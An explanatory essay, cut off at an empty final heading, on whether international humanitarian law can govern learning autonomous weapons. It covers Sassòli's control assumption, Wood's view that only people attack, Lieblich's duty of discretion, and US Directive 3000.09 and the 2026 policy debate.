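# Can international humanitarian law bind autonomous weapons that learn, and can their autonomy be limited?

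## Who the law of war binds, and what a learning weapon is

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs whom people may attack in war, which weapons they may use, and how they must treat anyone who is not fighting or has stopped. Most of it is in treaties, chiefly the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the Additional Protocols of 1977. Much of it is also customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed. Apart from some rules on mines, these texts do not mention weapons that select their own targets. Armed forces already use such weapons, known as autonomous weapon systems (AWS). States have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties.

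Suppose an army learns that enemy soldiers are travelling to the front in ordinary utility trucks. An officer launches an AWS over a stretch of road, with its sensors set to respond to trucks of that shape, and it destroys one that is carrying a family away from the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a Geneva-based organisation that works to promote and strengthen IHL. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, uses these two kinds of truck, one carrying soldiers and the other civilians, as an example of when the risk of a wrong strike is high.

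IHL forbids attacks on civilians. But the officer did not aim at this family or know that they were on the road. The weapon selected their truck, but no treaty places obligations on a weapon, so the weapon cannot have broken the rule. It is therefore unclear at first who did, or whether anyone did.

### Who owes the duties

In law, the addressee of a rule is whoever has a duty under it. An addressee can obey the rule or break it. The main addressees of IHL are states, which make the treaties and are responsible for what their soldiers and other agents do.

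The law of war also binds organised armed groups, although rebels sign no treaties. The ICRC explains in its online casebook that civilians need protection from rebels as much as from governments, and that government forces would have little reason to respect rules that didn't bind their opponents. Lawyers disagree much more about how the law comes to bind rebels than about whether it does. One explanation is that states, when they make rules for civil wars, implicitly give armed groups only as much international legal standing as they need to hold the duties in those rules. Another is that a state can legislate for everyone on its territory, so its treaty obligations reach the rebels through national law. The casebook lists three further explanations.

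The law also binds individuals, since states and armed groups can meet their obligations only through people. The duties of precaution, for example, fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Individuals can also be prosecuted under international criminal law, but its reach is narrower. The lawyer Shin-Shin Hua points out in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020) that international prosecutions deal with the gravest violations and require a guilty mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a guilty mind generally means at least knowing that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. An officer who carelessly skips a check may therefore put the state in breach of IHL without committing an international crime.

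Arguments about AWS often confuse the idea of an addressee with three others. One is the legal person, an entity that the law recognises as able to hold rights and duties. Being a legal person does not determine which duties an entity has. A charity is a legal person, so it can own a building and sue its landlord, but it has no duty to verify targets, because that duty falls on people who attack.

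The law can also regulate objects. In 1907 states agreed that automatic submarine contact mines had to become harmless when their users lost control of them. This rule governs how mines are built, but it binds the states that lay them rather than the mines themselves.

Who must answer for harm afterwards is a separate question. A manufacturer may owe compensation under national law for a defective weapon although it took no part in the attack. An attacker can kill civilians without breaking IHL, because the law tolerates some incidental harm. Writers on AWS speak of a responsibility gap when a weapon causes unlawful harm and no person can fairly answer for it. Hua describes how a gap might arise when a learning weapon that meets every legal requirement while working properly fails in a way that nobody could have foreseen.

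The law of war regulates the weapon over the road as an object but places no duties on it, and no state has made it a legal person. Some writers infer that the law cannot constrain it, but that does not follow from these facts alone.

### The rules an attack must meet

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at military objectives, which here include enemy combatants, and never at civilians. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank meets this test by its nature, but a utility truck meets it only while it serves the enemy's forces. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I presumes that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian.

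The rule of proportionality bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The comparison depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect at the time, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

Under the rules on precautions in attack, attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given both military and humanitarian considerations.

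IHL also prohibits indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires, even in normal use. An attack can be indiscriminate even when the weapon itself is lawful. The ICRC gives the example of a commander who activates an AWS built to hit troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

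Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty, known as the Article 36 review, applies long before the weapon is used in battle.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The ICRC defines an AWS as a weapon system that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, movement, sound or radar reflections. It strikes when the readings match a target profile, the set of readings that its makers or users have fixed as the trigger. The user therefore decides what kind of target the weapon will strike, and perhaps where and for how long it will operate, but does not choose the specific target and probably will not know beforehand which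 one it will be.

A weapon doesn't need a computer to meet this definition. A landmine's pressure plate is its sensor, and the weight needed to press it down is its target profile, so the ICRC treats mines as rudimentary AWS. The definition also covers the close-in guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. It excludes drones that fly themselves but attack only targets a person has chosen, and software that only recommends targets to a commander. Apart from mines, most AWS now in service fire at missiles, radars or ships in places where there are no civilians, and an operator watches and can intervene.

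Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think a definition that covers both a landmine and a drone with an onboard neural network is too broad for most purposes. The US Department of Defense uses much the same wording, and Lundgren and Wood point out that, read literally, it would cover a combat dog or even a human soldier. They propose limiting the definition to machines, keeping it as a base, and adding further terms to suit the weapon and the question at hand.

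Several governments instead defined autonomous weapons systems (AWS) very narrowly. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions from states and international organisations. A British definition, since replaced, required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". France's described weapons that did not yet exist. China's 2018 list of characteristics included that the weapon could not be switched off and that it could learn beyond human expectations. A government that uses a definition like these can renounce AWS without giving up anything it owns or plans to build.

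The group of experts that meets under the CCW settled in 2026 on wording close to the broad definition, though only for lethal systems. Lundgren and Wood report that the wording covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by its human operator. In a UN transcript from September 2026, the chair explains that a system still counts if people specify a class of targets and the system determines which members to engage. A weapon that searches for trucks of a certain shape would count under that reading.

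A common shorthand classifies weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on command. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself, but a supervisor can override it. With a human out of the loop, there is no human input or control after activation. These categories blur into one another because a supervisor's influence depends on the time available. A supervisor who has two seconds to study each target, instead of a minute, can still override the weapon but has little real influence. Hua cites the philosopher Andreas Matthias for the point that nobody can meaningfully intervene when the machine is too fast or has better information than its operator.

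Autonomy also varies from task to task within one weapon, which may search and track by itself but wait for permission to fire. The Geneva experts had already called autonomy a spectrum in 2018, in a passage that Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce. In engineering, autonomy means only that a machine carries out a task without someone directing it at that moment, so even a landmine has a little. The term can be confusing because philosophers also use it for the capacity to make genuine choices and answer for them, which a landmine lacks entirely.

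### How a weapon learns

In a conventional program, a person writes the rule, such as one that marks an object as a vehicle if it is longer than five metres and warmer than its surroundings. Machine learning replaces the written rule with a formula that contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for setting them. To train a system to recognise trucks, developers run thousands of pictures through it, each labelled with the right answer. The procedure measures how far off the system's answers were and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the errors are small, without anyone writing down what a truck looks like. In deep learning, the formula is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculations arranged in layers, and training also determines which features of the raw picture matter.

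In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a numerical reward for the results instead of being shown the right answers. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The designers of a missile-defence system, for example, might give points for each interception and deduct some for each wasted shot. The best-known demonstration is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and soon played far better than people do. Hua sees military promise in this, and also a difficulty, because a method free of human habits can arrive at moves no human would expect.

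For the law, it matters most whether a weapon keeps learning after activation. Write *x* for the sensor readings, *θ* for all the parameters together, and *f*(*x*, *θ*) for the system's output, such as "strike" or "do not strike". In a frozen system, *θ* stays fixed during use, so the same readings produce the same output throughout a campaign, unless the system is deliberately randomized. With in situ learning, *θ* keeps changing after activation. The weapon may ignore a truck on Monday and strike it on Friday, even if the sensor readings are identical, because the events of the week have changed *θ*.

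A frozen weapon can still change internally. Taddeo and Blanchard distinguish a system's internal states from its transition rules, which determine how it passes from one state to the next. A frozen weapon can store the position of a vehicle it detected a minute ago and behave differently because of it (*x* then has to include whatever is in memory). This changes the weapon's state but not its rules, whereas in situ learning changes the rules. An army can also retrain a frozen system at its base and send out a new version that is also frozen, but a change that affects how the weapon selects or strikes targets calls for a new legal review.

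The literature does not always distinguish these cases. Hua describes learning weapons as constantly learning, and reinforcement learning as a merger of training and use. That fits in situ learning but not reinforcement learning in general, since developers can train a system by reward in a simulator and freeze it before it leaves the laboratory. A lawyer therefore cannot infer from how a weapon was trained whether it is still learning. Lundgren and Wood treat in situ learning as a feature that some AWS might have. They object to including it in the definition of AWS because they think a weapon with that feature could almost certainly not pass the testing the law requires, and the definition would therefore settle the legal debate in advance.

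### Hard to foresee and hard to explain

Learned behaviour is often criticised as both unpredictable and inscrutable. Hua calls a system unpredictable if its behaviour is difficult to anticipate, and inscrutable if its behaviour is difficult to explain afterwards. A system can be one without the other. An engineer can fully explain how a landmine works, but nobody who lays one can tell who will step on it. Conversely, a neural network may misidentify one vehicle in a thousand in test after test, so its users can forecast the error rate quite well, but nobody can explain why it mistook a particular tractor for a tank. Hua's own example of inscrutability is an experimental car from the chip company NVIDIA, which learned to drive from human drivers' example. Its engineers had written no driving instructions, and it was not entirely clear how the car made its decisions.

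Freezing a system removes one source of surprise and leaves at least two. First, the weapon may meet sensor readings unlike anything in its training, such as those from a truck under a tarpaulin or a decoy the enemy has built to fool it, and nobody has checked what the formula yields in those cases. Second, even an officer who knew the formula perfectly would not know which trucks were going to come down the road. Learning in situ adds another source of surprise, because the formula itself keeps changing.

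Unpredictability matters most before a strike, when an officer has to estimate civilian harm or a reviewer has to judge a weapon that has never seen combat. Inscrutability matters more afterwards, when investigators want to know whether the family died because of a faulty sensor, a badly drawn target profile or a reckless launch. The ICRC wants weapons free of both defects. It compares using an AWS whose effects the user cannot understand, predict or explain to firing blind, and is even more concerned if the weapon's functioning can change after an attack has begun. Hua starts from the weapon's compliance with IHL rather than from human control, which opaque decision-making makes hard to exercise. Hua adopts the legal writer Alan Schuller's test of whether that compliance is reasonably predictable, but finds it too weak. Designers may one day be able to program a learning weapon to minimise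 civilian harm, and its compliance should then be predictable to an optimal level rather than a reasonable one. Such a weapon might spare more civilians than close human supervision would. The ICRC's standard requires the officer to know what else on that road could set the weapon off. Hua's requires good grounds for expecting the weapon to leave the families' trucks alone, and also requires its designers to program it to make that outcome as likely as they can.

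## Sassòli's 2014 article: can the law govern a weapon it does not address?

The worry about the officer's weapon can take the form of an argument:

1. IHL binds only its addressees.
2. A machine is not an addressee.
3. When an AWS strikes, the machine makes the decision to attack.
4. So IHL does not govern the decision to attack.

The first two premises are true under present law, but they are just as true of bullets, and nobody concludes that IHL leaves shooting unregulated. A soldier who has duties under IHL decides on each shot. When an AWS strikes, no addressee of IHL is deciding anything about the target, and the officer who launched it may be asleep. The argument therefore depends on the premise that the machine decides.

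"The decision to attack" could mean the officer's decision to launch an attack on this stretch of road, or the selection of which truck to hit, which the weapon's sensors and software made. If it means the launch, the premise is false, because a person made that decision. If it means the selection, the premise is roughly true, but it follows only that the weapon owed no duties. The officer still had duties when choosing the road, the hour and the target profile, and those choices helped determine which truck was hit.

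The argument that the strike is beyond the law's reach also depends on a false premise, that the law can govern a strike only if someone it addresses is deciding at the moment it happens. The rules on precautions already bind people who plan an attack days ahead, and the 1907 rule on sea mines binds a state whose ships may be hundreds of miles from the explosion.

But the defender of the law also needs an extra premise, because duties at launch constrain the strike only as far as the decisions made at launch constrain the weapon. If a learning weapon can come to do things that nobody chose and nobody could rule out, the officer may perform every duty with care and the law will still not have constrained what happened.

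### What Sassòli assumes about control

Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, stated that extra premise openly. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), he argued that autonomous weapons could lead to better respect for the law if they could perceive the information that the law makes relevant and apply the law to it, and if people could ensure that the weapons would not do what their creators did not want. He meant weapons that learn or adapt as circumstances change, and he wrote that none yet had the abilities he described. His definition is narrower than the ICRC's current one, which covers landmines, but it fits weapons that learn well.

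Sassòli was most explicit about addressees at an expert meeting that the ICRC held in Geneva in March 2014. In his summary of the talk, published in the ICRC's report *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), he assumes that even a weapon capable of learning cannot do anything its creators do not want it to do, or that people can at least limit its autonomy in this respect. He writes that people must limit it because the weapons "are not addressees of the law". He adds that people must always be able to predict what the weapons will do, since otherwise they cannot remain responsible for them, and only human beings are addressees of IHL.

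Sassòli thus accepts the first two premises of the objection and draws a different conclusion from them. Since the weapon cannot owe duties, the people who do owe them have to keep it within what they intend. (Taken literally, "only human beings" would leave out states. He can hardly mean that, because the same summary discusses what a state must do when it uses such weapons. The contrast he is drawing is with machines.)

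This answer holds only if the control exists, which Sassòli calls a preliminary technical assumption and does not claim to have shown. He also conflates two kinds of control, limiting what a weapon can do and predicting what it will do. An army might confine a weapon to an area of sea that only warships enter, and be sure that it will sink no fishing boat, without being able to predict which warship it will hit. Human responsibility seems to depend more on limiting the weapon than on predicting its actions. Sassòli asks for both, and if he means that each strike must be predictable, he asks for more than his argument requires.

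Engineers at the time could not promise either for the most capable software. A technical paper in the same ICRC report warned that many of the better-performing methods for classifying objects and making plans were often unpredictable, and that some used random processes. Regulators could not certify them for flight control or weapons release. Flights of AI-flown fighter aircraft have since tested whether a learned system can be kept within set limits.

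Control would achieve little without the other two conditions, because a weapon that does exactly what its makers want will comply with the law only if they want it to and have made it able to. Sassòli thought perception was the main challenge. A sensor over the road registers length, heat and shape, but whether the truck may lawfully be attacked depends on who is in it and what it is being used for. His standard for both perception and application is the average soldier. He would let an army weigh a weapon's advantages against its disadvantages by that standard, but separately for each attack, so good average results over a campaign would not justify using the weapon where a soldier would do better. The weapon would have to make this comparison itself and signal when it could not carry out an attack and a person should do so instead.

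Sassòli thought it might be wise to limit autonomous weapons, until the technology improved dramatically, to high-intensity fighting against declared hostile forces where no proportionality assessment is needed. Even there, the weapons would first have to be able to detect who is surrendering or otherwise out of the fight. He expected their use in counterinsurgency to take longer.

### Does targeting need a human judgement?

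Many critics thought that machines would never meet the first two conditions. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Bobillier excerpts in a teaching case that Sassòli supervised, Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons appeared incapable of following the rules of distinction and proportionality. It said they could not sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians, especially in wars where fighters wear no uniform and can be identified only by their conduct. This objection is about ability, so it would lapse if machines became good enough at telling the difference, but giving them legal duties would not weaken it.

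Sassòli agrees that machines cannot make subjective value judgements, but he does not think targeting requires them. He argues that it requires an objective assessment of facts. Several military manuals describe the application of the rules as subjective, but he asks whether they are describing an unfortunate reality or how things ought to be. He would like states to agree on a formula for proportionality, with a list of what counts and what does not, for human soldiers as well as machines. He concedes that manufacturers may be unable to model the endless variety of cases.

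The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) takes the opposite view. Its text on these weapons describes proportionality as a matter of values and interpretation that calls for human judgement. Sassòli has a good case against leaving the weighing to each officer's personal convictions, but it is harder to believe that no values are involved. To agree on a formula, states would have to decide how much civilian harm the destruction of a radar station can justify, and they could not find that figure by measurement. The value judgement would remain, but negotiators would make it in advance instead of the officer. That may be enough for Sassòli's purposes, since the machine would only have to apply the result.

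Sassòli's strongest doubt is whether a machine can assess the military advantage of a strike. He can imagine one estimating the risk to civilians, but military advantage is harder because it keeps changing with the commander's plans and with events on both sides. On the eve of an enemy offensive, destroying a fuel truck parked beside a row of houses may justify some risk to the houses. If the enemy calls off the offensive, the truck matters much less, though nothing the weapon's sensors can detect has changed. Sassòli concludes that unless the expected harm to civilians is nil or clearly negligible, even a perfectly programmed machine cannot apply the proportionality rule alone, and people must keep updating it on operations and plans. He calls this the most serious legal argument against weapons that stay fully autonomous for long periods. The argument applies equally to systems that learn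 in the field and systems that no longer learn, because both need this information from people.

Nathan Wood, who works on the ethics and laws of war at Hamburg University of Technology, answers the critics of machine ability in more detail in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026). He points out that IHL protects a soldier who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender, and that the other side has no duty to infer an unexpressed one. Software can recognise raised hands, a discarded rifle and uniforms. Where fighters wear no uniform, human soldiers often have to hold fire until someone takes part in the fighting. A program designed to be cautious could do the same, treating a lookout or a man phoning in mortar positions as a civilian unless the evidence was conclusive. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, likewise challenges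 the claim that machines can never comply with IHL because they lack human understanding.

Wood and Sassòli disagree about weapons with poor sensors. Sassòli wants a weapon to be deployed only if it can sense surrender. Wood thinks that a very limited system may still be lawful for some missions, because combatants are judged on the information reasonably available to them. A pilot strafing a trench cannot tell who in it is already too badly wounded to fight, and need not know as much as the infantry soldier who climbs down into it. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a pilot's poor view is a result of flying, whereas an army chooses a drone's sensors, and the duty of precaution covers the choice of weapon. Wood accepts that duty, so the disagreement is probably about how often the better weapon would be available.

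### Machines that cannot disobey

Sassòli writes that his first feeling about the new weapons was hope, because he had seen people commit many violations in armed conflicts but had never seen a robot commit one, although he admits that there were no robots in those conflicts. He argues that only human beings can deliberately break the rules they were told to follow. A robot does not hate or tire and has no instinct to save itself, so it can hold its fire until it has established that the target is legitimate. It also seems more reasonable to him to expect lawful conduct from an engineer in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier on a battlefield.

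Placing duties on soldiers is an uncertain way to control violence, because anyone who can obey a rule can also break it. If a weapon has no will of its own, it cannot choose to disobey when it strikes, so the law has to bind only the people who design and deploy it. In a footnote, Sassòli adds that words such as "atrocity" and "violation" do not properly apply to a machine.

However, a machine can fall short of its instructions without disobeying them. A weapon that learns in the field might come to treat speeding ambulances as troop carriers, endangering the patients without defying anyone. The absence of a will to disobey doesn't prevent errors like this, so it cannot replace Sassòli's third condition.

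A weapon's obedience also offers no protection against criminal orders. A soldier told to shoot prisoners may refuse, but a weapon will do whatever its programming allows. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, identify a subtler loss that occurs even when every order is lawful. The law of war permits soldiers to kill legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, so a soldier with an enemy conscript in his sights may let him go. They consider this capacity to do more than the rules demand central to how the law restrains war, and they object to AWS even if the weapons follow the rules better than people do. Their objection does not depend on any fault in the machine, nor does it affect the question of whom the law addresses. It is a reason to want a human present, but the law alone may not require one, since a commander who orders a lawful attack and gets one has broken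 no rule.

### Duties that fall due before the strike

Sassòli also addresses the time between the human decision and the strike. In his view, the addressees of every rule of IHL are people, including the planners and decision-makers who owe the duties of precaution. In his summary for the ICRC, he says these planners and decision-makers may be far from the attack in both time and place, provided that they define the parameters within which the weapon attacks, make sure it complies with them, and ensure it has the information it needs to apply them.

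This extends the duties back to when a programmer writes the targeting software, which may be in peacetime, when most of IHL does not yet apply. Sassòli suggests treating the law as covering all conduct by which a state aims to produce effects in an armed conflict. Even without that extension, he says, a state that enters a war with a weapon programmed to ignore the law has failed from the start to take all feasible precautions. He finds the programmer's criminal responsibility a harder question. He also says that "feasible" must refer to what the people using the machine can do, not what the machine can do.

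The duty to cancel an attack, which Sassòli calls particularly tricky, is the hardest to perform in advance because it arises when something changes after the launch. His solution is to turn it into a duty on the weapon's builders to make it as good as a human being at perceiving changes in its surroundings. On the road, the weapon would have to detect what an observer would notice, such as children climbing down from the back of a truck.

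Christof Heyns, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, spoke at the same meeting and doubted that courts would find any one person answerable when duties are spread so widely. There will always be people in what he called the "wider loop", who made, bought or activated the weapon. But each programmer usually writes only one part of the software, and the officer can plead that superiors authorised the weapon and that others understood it better. The current rules on command responsibility do not help, because they concern what human subordinates do. Heyns did not deny that the law binds the people in the wider loop, but he concluded that states have a duty to ensure meaningful human control over each attack.

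### Must a person judge each attack?

In remarks to the CCW experts on 15 April 2015, the campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, argued for human judgement on the grounds that the law is "a human framework, addressed to humans". The group said that a machine's computation is not equivalent to human deliberation within a society, so machines do not make legal judgements or apply legal rules. Its director, Thomas Nash, had described commanders as "the people upon whom the law bears" in his *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*.

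Sassòli agrees with the group about whom the law addresses but differs over what "applying" it involves. By a machine that applies IHL to the information it perceives, he means one whose output matches what the law requires. For the group, applying a rule requires a person to reason with it, and a correct output is no substitute. Better sensors cannot answer this objection, because even a weapon that never hit the wrong truck would not have applied the rule of distinction, and a person would still need to have done so.

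So it matters how much one human judgement can cover. The group argues that people must apply the rules to each attack in its specific circumstances, and that an attack has limits in time and space. If an army may call a month of autonomous strikes across a province a single attack, one decision on the first morning covers them all, and nobody considers the particular trucks. The group says a user has less control when the weapon operates for longer or over a wider area, when the indicators of a target are broader, and when more people and objects nearby match them. *Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019), a later paper for the group, points out that the rules on proportionality and precautions require an attacker to be able to assess the expected civilian harm.

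As the group points out, Sassòli's account leaves open the possibility of parameters so loose that the person who sets them has judged almost nothing. But the group's argument does not show that the law cannot govern an AWS, or that every use of one is unlawful. An officer who watches the traffic on one bridge and then sends a weapon over it for ten minutes has made a judgement about that attack. The group went on to argue for a prohibition on other grounds, including that several states had already rejected weapons that fire without a person pulling the trigger.

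Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, come closest to supplying the premise the original objection lacked. They had been developing the argument since *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), and Eliav Lieblich presented it to the CCW meeting in Geneva in April 2016. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, begins by observing that most wars now set a powerful state against an armed group, often in a territory with no government able to protect the people in it. The attacking state's power over those civilians resembles an administration's power over the people it governs, so the state should meet some of the standards that administrative law sets for officials.

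One of these is the duty to exercise discretion. An official with the power to grant licences must consider each application, and may not adopt a rigid rule beforehand and refuse to listen, which lawyers call fettering discretion. Lieblich gives two reasons for the ban. People are entitled to have their own case considered, and in a complicated world, deciding well over time requires adjusting to new circumstances. He finds a trace of the same idea in Additional Protocol I, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians. He reads that phrase as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before the trigger is pulled.

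Someone who launches an AWS has bound that discretion in advance. The weapon cannot take over the duty because it lacks metacognition, the ability to reflect on its own thinking. Lieblich finds problems with the obvious solutions. The programmers exercised discretion, but at the wrong time. The commander who deploys the weapon probably cannot predict how it will operate. If the commander can predict this exactly, the weapon is too simple to satisfy the complex standards of IHL, and if people can adjust it until the last minute, it may not be autonomous. Programming it to freeze in complex situations doesn't help either, since recognising that a situation is complex takes discretion.

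If this is right, Sassòli is wrong to think that planners can do their duty from a distance by setting parameters. But this does not support the original objection, because on Lieblich and Benvenisti's view the law governs the strike through the person who launched the weapon, who broke the law by launching it.

The strength of this argument depends on the phrase "constant care". Lieblich says the phrase is reminiscent of the administrative duty, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the states that drafted it meant to import that duty. His reading also seems to prohibit too much. A sea mine binds discretion as completely as any weapon can, yet in 1907 states regulated automatic contact mines without banning all of them. Lieblich's reply about simple weapons works for a crowded town but not for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, where a simple rule may be all that the law requires.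 He extends the argument to battlefields without civilians by pointing out that somebody must still judge whether a soldier is out of the fight, but incoming missiles don't raise that question.

His conclusion also includes a condition that separates him from the Article 36 group. He would deny AWS the final decision to kill as long as they cannot exercise true discretion. If a machine could, his objection would apparently no longer apply, even though the machine would still not be an addressee of the law. His case against the weapons therefore rests on a claim about ability after all, though the ability is much more demanding than telling a soldier from a civilian. The group's point about whom the law addresses would hold however much the machine improved.

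### Wood's answer: only people attack

Wood rejects the premise that the machine makes the decision to attack. He writes that IHL obliges belligerents, "not their equipment". Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, and in Wood's view only an agent can act. He holds that an AWS merely executes a process, as a shell follows the path set when it was fired. The attack is what the officer does when deploying the weapon, and the law applies to the officer's conduct. An earlier version of this idea appears in the 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch by Schmitt, an American military lawyer, which opens with Seneca's remark that a sword is only a tool in a killer's hands.

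Wood tests the idea on an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians usually work inside, and a few dozen more work in the office building next door. He supposes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the command centre and may damage the offices. The attacker can instead send a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less so. The drone will probably kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

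Wood argues that the drone does not violate distinction, even though it may seem to single out civilians while the bomb kills them incidentally. He asks who would have committed a violation, and when, since the attacker directed both weapons at the same military objective and the drone did not attack anyone in the legal sense. Because the drone should kill fewer civilians, he concludes that the duty to minimise harm makes the bomb unlawful and the drone obligatory.

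The example is persuasive partly because the officer has aimed the drone at a building that is a military objective as a whole, whatever the drone does inside. On the road, the officer has aimed the weapon at whatever trucks of a certain shape come along, and each is a separate target that may or may not be military. Wood addresses such cases when he discusses anti-tank weapons that may mistake construction vehicles for armour. He says that using them may be unlawful where such vehicles are around, depending on the risk to civilians, the importance of the targets and the alternatives. On that view, any breach would lie in the officer's choice to launch over that road.

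Even if the selection is a process and not a decision, the officer's judgement may not have covered it. To show that it did, Wood also relies on prediction. He says that what the drone does can be traced to the officer because the officer could predict it, and he asks whether any given system is predictable enough for its particular mission. This standard is more workable than Sassòli's demand that people always be able to predict what the weapon does, and it allows for systems whose behaviour varies within a known range. The drone in Wood's example has a known error rate, so the officer can expect three to five deaths and compare that toll with the bomb's. If the drone kept learning inside the building, the officer would need some reason to think the rate still held when the drone reached the second floor.

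## Official texts that place the duties on people

The US Department of Defense takes a position similar to Wood's claim that only people attack. In section 6.5.9.3 of the 2023 edition of the Law of War Manual, its legal guidance for its own personnel, the Department states that the rules on attacks place obligations on persons and not on weapons. The law therefore does not require a weapon to make legal judgements, whatever its software can detect about a target. Whether the strike on the family's truck was lawful depends on what the officer knew and did.

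Placing the duties on people turns many objections to autonomous weapons into questions about their users. If a weapon cannot tell a family from a squad of soldiers, the officer has to allow for that when choosing where to send it. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* also highlights a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A sensor cannot fulfill that duty, so the officer has to, and may launch a weapon against trucks on a road only with grounds for treating them as military. It is less clear whether the officer needs information about each truck or only about the traffic in general, but either answer is compatible with the premise that people hold the duties.

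### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" judgement

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the policy for building and using autonomous weapons. Designers must build them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Testing must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator.

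These tests compare the weapon's behaviour with its users' intentions, and the users have a separate duty to act lawfully. The result resembles Sassòli's condition that people must be able to stop a weapon from doing what its creators do not want. But Sassòli wanted people to ensure this, whereas the directive only requires them to minimise the probability and consequences of failure.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "human judgment" here means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, since the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A sailor protecting a ship from missiles may only need to switch the system on and watch it, while an officer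 who sends a weapon over a public road may need somebody observing the traffic. The standard can cover both, but it gives a lawyer little help in a dispute, because anyone who thinks the officer did enough will call the level appropriate. Allied governments are no more precise. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

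The directive requires three senior officials to approve an AWS before formal development, and three to approve it again before it enters service. The Department exempts some systems from this review, including supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which strike only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

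None of this bans AWS. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon had believed AWS were prohibited, while advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling them. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the legal and accountability concerns and found that it did not radically change the original 2012 policy.

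The Department did not revise the directive in 2025, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. No new version appears to have become public by early December.

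Congress may meanwhile put the standard into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee included the standard in the draft defence bill it finished on 10 June. As set out in the draft, the standard would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the system keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets. An inspector could check for these features more easily than judge what is "appropriate".

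Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recalls that the Pentagon's dispute in February 2026 with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was partly about the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company could block or disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against this policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the rule on ending contracts as aimed at companies that limit the government's use of their technology, and adds that many see it as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. Trump's policy fits well with the manual, since if all that matters is whether the user acts lawfully, a supplier has no obvious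 reason to forbid lawful uses. But a supplier may know better than its customer how a model fails, and an officer who ignored a supplier's warning about such failures would find it harder to claim to have taken every feasible precaution.

### What states agreed in 2019

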